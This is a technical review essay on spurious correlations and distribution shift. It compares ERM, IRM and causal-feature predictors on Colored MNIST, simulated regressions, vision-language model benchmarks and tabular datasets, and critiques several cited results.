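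The covariate-shift version has no label noise. Ahuja and colleagues coloured the digits at random and then kept more of the images whose colour matched the label (for the test set, more whose colour didn't). The match rates are again 90%, 80% and 10%, but P(Y|X) stays the same because the digit alone determines the label. If a quarter of the labels had been wrong before this selection, the data would have had the same distribution as in the anti-causal version.

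### What ERM would learn from unlimited data

With unlimited data, the classifier with the lowest pooled error picks the more probable label for each combination of digit and colour. We can work out its errors by assuming that the two training environments are the same size and that half the digits are 5 or more. The average colour noise in training is then 0.15.

In the anti-causal version, a 7 has label 1 and is red, the wrong colour for that label, with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.11. It has label 0 and is red, the right colour for that label, with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.21. The better guess for a red 7 is therefore 0, the label that matches its colour. The best guess also follows the colour for every other combination of digit and colour, so the best rule for the pooled training data ignores the digit. This rule errs on 15% of the training pool and 90% of the test images.

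In the confounded version, the label is wrong for 65% of green training images and 6% of red ones. The best rule is to read the digit and reverse the answer if the image is green, which is written Y_g ⊕ C. This rule is wrong only on images with colour noise, so it also errs on 15% of the pooled training images and 90% of the test images.

In this version, colour alone barely predicts the label and becomes informative only in combination with the digit. In the first training environment, 70% of the images labelled 1 and 70% of those labelled 0 are red. A developer who checked each feature's correlation with the label would therefore find nothing suspicious about colour.

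For the hybrid, the best rule predicts 1 if the digit is at least 5 or the image is green. At test time it is wrong on 25% of the high digits and 90% of the low ones, for an overall error of 57.5%.

A rule that uses only the digit misclassifies 25% of images in every environment of all three versions. In the covariate-shift version, that rule makes no errors, and ERM converges to it.

### More data

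Ahuja and colleagues trained small neural networks on 1,000 to 60,000 images, with ten runs at each size. These are the average test errors, in per cent:

| Version | ERM, 1,000 images | ERM, 10,000 | ERM, 60,000 | IRM, 1,000 images | IRM, 10,000 | IRM, 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47.3 | 15.8 | 8.2 | 42.8 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| Confounded | 65.2 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 44.9 |
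| Anti-causal | 78.0 | 74.7 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 60.4 | 32.8 |
| Hybrid | 65.4 | 62.1 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 51.5 | 32.8 |

Under covariate shift, more data solves the problem. ERM's 47% error with 1,000 images shows that a small sample can make a model rely on colour even when there is no asymptotic bias. In the other three versions, sixty times as much data changes ERM's error by at most six percentage points, and in the confounded version the error rises slightly.

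In these three versions, IRM is no better than ERM with 1,000 images but much better with 60,000. Its error in the confounded version is still 44.9%, only a little better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations from confounders are harder to remove and may need more samples. Another possibility is that IRM moved partway towards a constant prediction, which satisfies its constraint and is wrong on half the images.

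### Why trained networks miss the calculated limits

ERM's test errors of 72.0% and 67.6% are well below the 90% calculated for unlimited data. Memorisation is a likely reason. Ahuja and colleagues ran ERM for 100 passes through the data, which is probably long enough for a network to memorise many of the wrong labels. Such a network may repeat the label of a similar training image instead of giving the more probable label.

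A network that copied the label of a random training image with the same colour and the same kind of digit (high or low) would give a red 7 the label 0 only 65% of the time. The table compares this copying rule with the trained networks. The last row comes from *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026), in which Zheng and Teng also trained ERM on grey digits with a quarter of the labels wrong.

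| Training data | Test error of the best pooled rule | Test error of the copying rule | Test error of trained ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Confounded | 90% | 67% | 68% |
| Hybrid | 57.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Grey digits | 25% | 37.5% | 35.5% |

The copying rule is much closer to the trained networks wherever the two rules differ noticeably. This doesn't prove that memorisation is the cause, and neither paper tests whether it is. If it is, preventing memorisation would lower ERM's error on the training pool and raise its error on the test set.

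With the same anti-causal colour-noise rates, Zheng and Teng's IRM erred on 84.8% of test images, compared with 32.8% for the IRM of Ahuja and colleagues. On new images from the two training environments, Zheng and Teng's IRM erred on 14.8% and 17.9%, close to the 10% and 20% for a rule that predicts from colour alone. We would expect these figures if the IRM penalty was too weak to matter and the network had memorised few labels. IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST therefore depends on how it is trained.

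### The same comparison in linear regression

The simulated regressions of Ahuja and colleagues, whose ERM results appeared earlier, avoid the problem of memorisation because the linear model has only ten coefficients. They all come from one set of equations, in which a hidden variable H can affect the causes X1, the target Y and the spurious features X2, and Y can also affect X2. Removing H's effects gives the anti-causal case, removing Y's effect on X2 gives the confounded case, and keeping both gives the hybrid case.

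The table adds IRM and the hybrid case, again measuring the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the target:

| Simulated data | ERM, 50 examples | ERM, 2,000 | IRM, 50 examples | IRM, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.48 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Anti-causal | 1.57 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Hybrid | 1.81 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.58 |

In the confounded case, IRM outperforms ERM with little data, but the two methods perform equally well at 2,000 examples because ERM has almost no asymptotic bias in that setting.

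IRM's error also levels off. In the anti-causal case, it is 0.53 with 1,000 examples and 0.54 with 2,000. IRM's guarantee doesn't apply here because two environments are far too few for ten features. Ahuja and colleagues also chose the penalty weight using held-out data from the training environments, where a model that uses X2 predicts better. This favours a weak penalty, and the options included a weight of zero, which is ERM.

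### Larger models

A larger model can represent more rules, including biased ones. With the confounded digits, for example, a model that only adds separate contributions from the digit and the colour cannot represent "reverse the answer if the image is green". Since colour alone is uninformative, such a model would learn to use only the digit and err on 25% of test images. A network flexible enough to combine the two features learns that rule, which fails on the test images.

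Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found another way that model size can matter. In their setting, the target depends only on a core feature, such as the boat in a photograph, and independent noise. A spurious feature, such as blue water, is correlated with the core feature. The target is not confounded and no feature is anti-causal, so ordinary least squares gives the spurious feature no weight on average.

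A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss, changes this. Suppose both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the true coefficients are 1 and 0. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, the fitted coefficients are 0.81 and 0.14. Splitting the weight between two correlated features makes the sum of squares smaller.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide "random features" model, a network in which only the last layer is trained, behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty even when nobody has added one. This implicit penalty depends on the activation function and is proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples. Making an already wide network wider doesn't remove the penalty, but more data shrinks it. The reliance on the spurious feature that comes from this penalty is therefore different from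 asymptotic bias, although the two would look alike on a single dataset.

Bombari and Mondelli's experiments with two-layer networks agree with the theory. Networks trained on coloured digits or on photographs of boats and trucks relied on colour or background even with almost no explicit penalty. Ordinary tuning doesn't remove this reliance either. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under conditions that include enough data, the λ with the lowest error on familiar data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still increases with λ.

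### More varied environments

Zheng and Teng argue that larger differences between training environments bring ERM closer to the invariant predictor. They tested this on the anti-causal version of Colored MNIST by raising the colour noise in the second training environment from 0.2 to 0.5. ERM's test error fell from 71.7% to 50.5%. Its error on new images from the first environment rose from 16.4% to 23.7%, as one would expect if the model relied less on colour.

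They also swapped the colours of the test images, which changed ERM's accuracy by 56.5 percentage points when the second rate was 0.2 and by 27.2 points when it was 0.5. The more varied data roughly halved the model's dependence on colour but did not remove it.

The improvement comes from noisier colour, not from more variety. Raising the second environment's rate to 0.5 raises the average colour noise from 0.15 to 0.30. Colour then matches the label in only 70% of training images, while the digit matches it in 75%, so the best rule for the pooled data switches from colour to digit. Two identical environments with a rate of 0.3 would give the same pooled distribution, and ERM would treat both cases the same way because it doesn't use environment labels.

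The switch should happen when the second rate passes 0.4. With unlimited data, the test error would then drop from 90% to 25% at once. In the experiments, the error declined gradually, from about 72% at a rate of 0.2 to about 44% at 0.65. The copying rule predicts a gradual decline, with an error of 52% at a rate of 0.5, close to the 50.5% observed.

A regression experiment by Zheng and Teng has the same problem. In it, X2 is Y plus noise, and the noise in Y has variance 1. One dataset has three environments, in which the noise in X2 has variance 1, 2 and 3. The other has thirty, with variances from 1 to 30. ERM came closer to the true coefficients with thirty environments. For unlimited data, X2's pooled coefficient is

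1/(1 + average noise variance in X2)

which is 0.33 for the first dataset and 0.06 for the second. Thirty identical environments with a noise variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06. The extra environments helped because X2 was a worse guide to Y in most of them.

Zheng and Teng also present general theorems that a large enough shift between training environments guarantees a good predictor. These can't be right as stated, because they apply to any estimator, including one that ignores the data. Their main tool is Fano's lemma, which gives a lower bound on an estimator's error, not an upper bound.

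The most useful environments to collect are those where the spurious link is weak or reversed. With rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the link would cancel in the pooled data, as it did in the earlier examples that used environment weights. Adding environments that differ in other ways, such as handwriting, would not change ERM's reliance on colour. IRM can use variety directly because it compares environments. In Zheng and Teng's runs, IRM's test error fell from 84.8% to 42.6% when the second environment's rate rose to 0.5, although the average rate changed as well.

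### Large pretrained models

Nobody can draw the causal graph of a web-scale training set, so studies of pretrained models begin with the errors the models make. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a spurious feature. The researchers then generated pairs of images with and without that feature, and kept a case only if the feature lowered some model's accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. This left 124 cases, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones that contain the feature.

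None of the 15 models tested got more than 37.9% of the original questions right, which is less than the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to how the researchers chose the questions, which are ones GPT-4o had previously got wrong. GPT-4o scored only 15.3% on them, and other models probably make many of the same mistakes. The comparison of images with and without the feature is better evidence that the feature matters.

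These tests show that models rely on a correlation, but they don't distinguish confounded cases from anti-causal ones. Some cases look anti-causal. In one, the image shows a person with an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining. Rain causes people to open umbrellas, so an umbrella is normally a reasonable clue to the weather.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether varied training examples help with spurious features that were absent from training. They fine-tuned two open models on synthetic images from some of the cases and tested them on the others. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for a Llama model and from 35.2% to 78.4% for a Qwen model. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8% for the Llama model and from 81.2% to 67.2% for the Qwen model.

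Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to avoid shortcuts in general, and that the models' usual accuracy depends partly on shortcuts. The results also fit the simpler explanation that the models learned to reject tempting answers. The tempting answer was always wrong in the fine-tuning images, so a model could improve by rejecting it, but this would also hurt its accuracy on ordinary questions. Mixing ordinary questions into the fine-tuning reduced this drop in accuracy, but it also reduced the gain.

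*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the effects of model size and data size. It evaluates 194 public models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them for the tasks. Two of the tests involve spurious features. In CelebA, the models must recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. In UrbanCars, they must tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object may both suggest the wrong answer. Each model's score is its accuracy on the group of images where it does worst.

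| Rank correlation with | Ordinary accuracy (ImageNet) | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to be trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars it was worse by 4.2 percentage points on average, but it was better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and some differences exceeded 40 points. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't reliably help, but only weak evidence that it harms.

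Training data seems to matter more. The association with training-set size held even for images where both the background and the object were misleading. This is consistent with the results on Colored MNIST, where the extra data came from the same two environments. A larger web collection may also contain more unusual combinations of cars and backgrounds, but the study did not measure this.

The study also attributes gains of up to 25 points to data curation, but the average gains differed between benchmarks. Models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions of a billion-image collection both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered version averaged 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for the unfiltered version. Like SpuriVerse, these tests measure reliance on a correlation without identifying its cause.

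Researchers still treat such shortcuts as a problem in newer models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to remove learned links between objects and backgrounds, and tests it on open models, including Qwen3.5-9B.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tests the effect of size more cleanly than the comparison of public image models, which could only approximately hold the data fixed as the models grew. It compares three versions of the Tülu 3 language model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, that were fine-tuned on the same examples. Those examples contain accidental correlations between the prompt and the style of the answer. For instance, the models learned to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and to return code without any introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function". The smallest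 model learned these habits most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree, and there was no clear trend with size. The experiment again tests only correlations.

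## Why does ERM often match or beat causal predictors on real data?

ERM often does well on real data because non-causal features add information, and the environments in most benchmarks don't differ enough to make those features misleading. Causal predictors also do worse in practice than in theory because researchers seldom observe every cause of the target, and the effect of a cause can itself change between environments. Some researchers reply that few benchmarks contain correlations that reverse, which is where ERM's bias would cause the largest errors.

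### From training methods to causal features

In one of the first broad comparisons, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested ERM against many training methods designed to generalise to new environments, including IRM and risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in risk between the training environments. No method systematically outperformed ERM on image datasets. Gardner and colleagues (2023) found much the same for tabular data on the TableShift benchmark.

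Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, asked a more direct question. If a model uses only the causes of the target, does it predict better in a new environment than a model that uses everything? They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from TableShift. The features in these tasks are facts about people, such as age or education, so Nastl and Hardt could consult published research on what causes what. They sorted the features into overlapping sets:

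- A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The *arguably causal* set contains the causal features, plus those that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.

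In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
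| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each feature set, they trained tree ensembles such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for robustness. On the eight tasks with at least two large enough training environments, they added IRM, REx and three other causal methods. They ran 50 trials of each method with different settings and kept the settings with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. This selection rule puts IRM at a disadvantage, as it did in the simulated regressions described earlier, but it treats all the feature sets alike. The main comparison used 42,000 trained models.

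### All features won in every task

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features had the highest accuracy in both old and new environments, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| The causal-feature model did little more than predict the most common label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy dropped significantly less in the new environment with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| The drop was indistinguishable between all features and arguably causal ones | 15 of 16 |
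| Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |
| A causal method such as IRM beat ordinary methods trained on the arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

The size of the drop in performance is a poor measure of robustness on its own. Hospital mortality was the only task in which performance dropped less with the causal features than with all features. In that task, the causal model predicted the most common label regardless of its inputs, so changes in those inputs could not affect its predictions.

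Nastl and Hardt were surprised that anti-causal features helped when combined with causes. On their own, these features did no better in the training environments than always predicting the most common label, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. A feature can be informative without improving accuracy, because it changes the best guess only if it moves a probability past 50%. Suppose 10% of all people have diabetes, and 20% of people with high blood pressure do. The best guess is "no diabetes" for both groups. But for an older, obese patient whose risk is already 40%, learning that they have high blood pressure could raise the risk past 50% and change the guess.

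Theory also supports keeping some effects of Y as predictors, because the invariant predictor uses such an effect if the mechanism behind it is the same everywhere, as with the laboratory test X3 in the earlier example. Diabetes, for instance, may well raise blood pressure in much the same way in every group of patients.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in classifying the features could explain their results. They removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. The only subsets that beat the full feature set came from ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the random subsets that did so left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception doesn't support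 using only causal features.

Nastl and Hardt also used algorithms to select the causes. Invariant causal prediction selected a cause in one of six tasks. The PC and FCI algorithms, which infer causal graphs from patterns of conditional independence, were each run on 14 tasks; PC selected a cause in four and FCI in one. Both selected high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although it is more plausibly an effect. Models trained on the selected features never outperformed models trained on all features. Another algorithm, run on a sample of 1,000 people, selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

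Nastl and Hardt use only one out-of-domain test set per task, so they don't measure the highest risk over many environments, which is what the worst-case theorems are about. They accept those theorems but question whether the assumptions behind them hold in data like theirs.

### Missing causes

A model restricted to four or five known causes leaves out a lot of predictive information. In the hospital mortality task, the causal model uses five of 7,491 features. Comparing it with a model that uses all of them therefore measures the combined effect of losing unstable features and losing real causes that nobody could confirm.

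Results from Reddy and colleagues help to separate the two. They used the same feature sets on eight of the datasets, and showed these average accuracies in new environments in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the highest group risk) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
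| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For XGBoost, the arguably causal features account for 6.8 of the 7.1 points between causal features and all features. Clearly non-causal features add only 0.3 points, and they slightly reduce accuracy for three of the other four methods. Most of the advantage of using all features in these data therefore comes from features that may be causes, although the arguably causal set also contains features that Y affects. A third-party summary of the final paper by Reddy and colleagues gives lower averages for XGBoost (64.4%, 72.8% and 72.9%) but the same pattern.

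The low scores of IRM and REx are weaker evidence. In the first version of the paper, Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings of each method instead of tuning it. With all features, REx was only 59.7% accurate even in the training environments, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary neural network. A gap that large suggests that REx was poorly trained. Nastl and Hardt tuned these methods and found that they usually performed between ordinary models trained on causal features and those trained on arguably causal ones.

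Missing causes can also make the remaining ones unstable predictors, as missing family wealth does in example C. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a mechanism is stable only given all its inputs, and that a dataset rarely contains them all.

Measurement error has a similar effect. Suppose Y = X1 + ε, but the dataset records X1 with added error of variance 1. The slope of Y on the recorded value is 0.5 where X1 has variance 1 and 0.75 where it has variance 3. The causal effect of X1 is 1 in both places, but an analyst who sees only the recorded value cannot fully use it. Machlanski and colleagues point out that an accurately recorded effect of Y may then predict Y better than a poorly recorded cause.

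### Causes that change and correlations that don't

Machlanski and colleagues re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target differs between environments. They chose the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. Many of the features whose relation to the target changed most were labelled causal, such as place of birth and race for income, and age for public health coverage. The relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. A model that uses all the features can rely on the stable ones, so its advantage is unsurprising.

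They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or used data in which hidden confounders also affect the causes. Another possible explanation is that the relation between Y and one cause also depends on the other causes. If older people are richer in one state than in another, age will predict public coverage differently in the two states even if both have the same rules.

The effect of a cause may also truly differ between domains. In Nastl and Hardt's example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. Social scientists expect such variation. In the linear model, it means that γ changes, so the worst-case argument for γX1 no longer applies. ASSISTments may be an example, if the difficulty of a given skill varies between schools.

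Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the causal model wins. The target is

Y = aX + s·(bᵀr) + noise

where r is a set of features that they call non-causal. They train at s = 1 and test at s = 1 or s = −1. The model that uses all the features wins in the first test and the model that uses X alone wins in the second.

Suppose r has mean zero and is independent of X, and bᵀr has variance v. With unlimited data, the all-features model then adds (1 − s)²v to the noise, and the model with X alone adds s²v. The all-features model therefore predicts better whenever s is above ½, which means the link has to lose more than half its strength before the causal model is better. The simulation also shows that stability matters more than the causal label. Since r appears in the equation for Y, it could equally be called a cause with an unstable effect. If a had changed sign instead, the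 model restricted to X would have done badly.

### Mild shifts and human labels

Mild shifts explain a large part of the results. In examples A and B, ERM kept its advantage until the spurious link had lost well over half its strength. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features had the best accuracy only after a strong shift. The environments in their real data are mostly groups or institutions within one country, which differ, but probably not by enough to reverse the relation between diabetes and blood pressure, for example.

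Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason. They argue that if every environment is a reweighted version of every other, with positive weights, the classifier with the lowest error in one has the lowest error in all. This is correct if the weights depend only on the features, which is covariate shift, but it can fail if they also depend on Y. For example, reweighting patients by disease status, with positive weights, can turn a population where half have the disease into one where only 1% do. With the medical test described earlier, this changes the best guess after a positive result from "disease" to "healthy".

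The suggestion still partly applies when P(Y|X) changes, because accuracy depends only on which label is more likely. If a patient's probability of disease is 90% in one hospital and 60% in another, the best guess in both is that the patient has the disease. A comparison based on squared error or cross-entropy would be affected by the difference.

Human labelling could explain the image results, because an annotator's label is an effect of the image. If annotators apply the same standards in every environment and the image contains all the information they used, the environments differ only by covariate shift, and ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor as the data grow. This fits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that no method systematically beat ERM. Human labelling does little to explain the results on tabular tasks, where the target is usually a recorded fact such as a death or a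 person's income.

### Confounders that remain active

The bias from a confounder can help prediction while the confounder is still at work in the new environment. In example C, where family wealth H affects both schooling and earnings, the structural slope is 1 and ERM's is 1.5. A predictor fitted to each region separately does better than either:

| Variance of H in the new region | Structural slope | ERM trained at variance 1 | Region's own slope |
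|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.25 | 1.8 |

The entries are risks. The last column is the lowest risk that any predictor based on schooling can have in that region.

If only the variance of H changes, we can find the region's own slope from local schooling data alone, with no earnings labels. A variance of 5 in schooling implies that H has variance 4, so the right slope is 1.8. But if schooling varies more for some other reason and H is unchanged, the right slope is 1.2. Using 1.8 then gives a risk of 3.6, compared with 2 for the structural slope, so adapting to an environment on a false assumption can be worse than not adapting.

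*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for classification. Its method averages the predictions for each value of the hidden confounder, weighted by how likely that value is given the features. As Reddy and colleagues describe it, the method trains a separate expert for each value and requires the training data to cover every value that occurs in the new environment. Consistent with this, Blaas and colleagues conclude that common methods that look for invariant features don't in general produce robust predictors in the medical diagnosis setting they study.

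### A general argument for environment-specific relations

Reddy and colleagues claim to prove that hidden confounding makes invariance insufficient. They measure a prediction Ŷ by its mutual information with the target, I(Y;Ŷ), which is the number of bits of information that the prediction gives about Y. Write φ for the representation that the model extracts from X, and E for the environment label. Their starting point is an exact identity, which we can write as

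I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) + D − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

The first term is the information that φ gives about Y within each environment. The last is the information in φ that the final prediction fails to use. In between stands

D = ½[I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y)] + ½[I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ)]

whose four terms measure different kinds of shift. I(Y;E|φ), for example, is zero if the distribution of Y given φ is the same in every environment.

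They then consider a hidden confounder U that affects X and Y and whose distribution depends on the environment. They argue that D vanishes if X causes Y or Y causes X. Only the first and last terms of the identity remain, so a model should use everything it can learn about Y within each environment. Methods such as IRM, which are designed to remove what is specific to an environment, would then have the wrong objective.

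The step that removes D is wrong. For the case where X causes Y, Reddy and colleagues give two inequalities:

I(φ;E|Y) ≥ I(φ;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|φ)

The first makes the first bracket in D zero or negative, and the second makes the other bracket zero or positive. But both brackets equal I(φ;Y) − I(φ;Y|E) by the chain rule for mutual information, so both inequalities can hold only if both brackets are zero. When Y causes X, Reddy and colleagues reverse both signs, and the same problem arises. Neither causal graph implies that the brackets are zero.

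The result can be far off. Suppose two regions are equally common, with U = 0 for everyone in the first and U = 1 for everyone in the second. X equals U for 90% of people. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.1 if U = 0 and 0.8 if U = 1, plus another 0.1 if X = 1. So U affects X and Y, and X affects Y. Let the prediction be X itself, so that none of the information in X goes unused. In the pooled data, X gives 0.34 bits of information about Y, because it shows which region a person probably comes from. Within each region it gives only 0.006 bits, which is the prediction's entire value under the two-term formula.

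The first inequality fails in this example. Reddy and colleagues defend it by noting that conditioning on Y, a common effect of X and U, opens a new path between X and the environment. That is true, but X already depends on the environment through U, and once we know Y, X adds less information about the environment.

The error remained after review. The ICLR 2026 slides still show both pairs of inequalities and the two-term result, now as Theorem 2. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues build on that result in another talk at the conference, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*.

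Mutual information is also an odd target for this purpose, because it doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. On Colored MNIST, the rule that predicts from colour is wrong on 10% of images in one training environment and on 90% of test images. Its predictions carry 0.53 bits of information about the label in both cases, because a rule that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time.

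The simpler argument for environment-specific predictors, which example C illustrates, still holds. The predictor fitted to an environment has the lowest risk there by definition, but it is hard to find without labels from that environment.

### An impossible measurement

The first version of the paper also reports estimates of the four kinds of shift on the eight datasets. For seven of them, the estimate of I(Y;E|X) is close to 2. This can't be right, because the targets are binary and nothing can provide more than 1 bit of information about a binary variable.

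The chain rule lets us calculate what the value should be from the other three estimates, as I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E):

| Dataset | Reported I(Y;E\|X) | Implied by the other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Public coverage | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Hypertension | 1.88 | 0.24 |
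| ASSISTments | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Reddy and colleagues' published code estimates mutual information with npeet, a general-purpose estimator, and the error probably arose there. The conference slides give no values for I(Y;E|X). The implied values come from the same estimator, so they are rough.

Reddy and colleagues take the large values as a sign that hidden confounding shifts are present in all these datasets. The implied values are 0.1 bits or less in five of the eight. If they are roughly right, P(Y|X) differs between environments but usually not by much, which supports mild shifts as the explanation at least as well as hidden confounding. A change in P(Y|X) also doesn't identify its cause. To support their reading, they asked GPT-4o to list possible confounders. One of its suggestions, that state policies affect both household income and the receipt of food stamps, is plausible but untested.

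In the same estimates, D for the raw features is between −0.05 and 0.01 bits on all eight datasets, so the two-term formula may be nearly accurate there, although it isn't a theorem.

Reddy and colleagues also tracked how each term changed as they moved from causal features to larger sets. With XGBoost, I(φ;Y|E) changed in the direction their theory predicts in 89% of cases, more often than with any other method. This supports the theory only modestly, because adding features can never reduce the information that X contains about Y within an environment. Only the information the model extracts, or the estimate of it, can fall.

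### Do benchmarks contain reversals?

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, and a plot of one accuracy against the other is close to a straight line. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line", after a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues. On these benchmarks, the best strategy is to fit the training environments as well as possible, which is what ERM does.

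Example A shows when to expect the pattern. For predictors of the form X1 + cX2, trained where the confounding has strength 1, the training risk falls from 1 to 0.63 to 0.5 as c goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5. In an environment with half the confounding, the risk also falls, from 1 to 0.83 to 0.81. Where the confounding is reversed, the risk rises from 1 to 1.63 to 2.5, so the predictor with the lowest training risk performs worst there.

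Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can test causal methods only if its spurious correlations reverse or become much noisier in the new environment. They show that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. If they are right, a benchmark with accuracy on the line can't test whether a model has learned the invariant relation, and ERM's success on it was to be expected.

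The comparison also depends on how accuracy is scored. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) proposes a causal method that was only competitive with others in average accuracy across environments, but had the best accuracy in the worst environment. The paper calls for more real datasets with difficult environments.

Benchmarks chosen for their reversals favour the invariant predictor by construction. A win on such a benchmark shows that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold. Nastl and Hardt therefore place the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods, and ask them for real datasets where these methods succeed. They name some candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, predicting deaths in a hospital that has changed its records system, and recognising animals in the wildlife photographs from Beery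 and colleagues.
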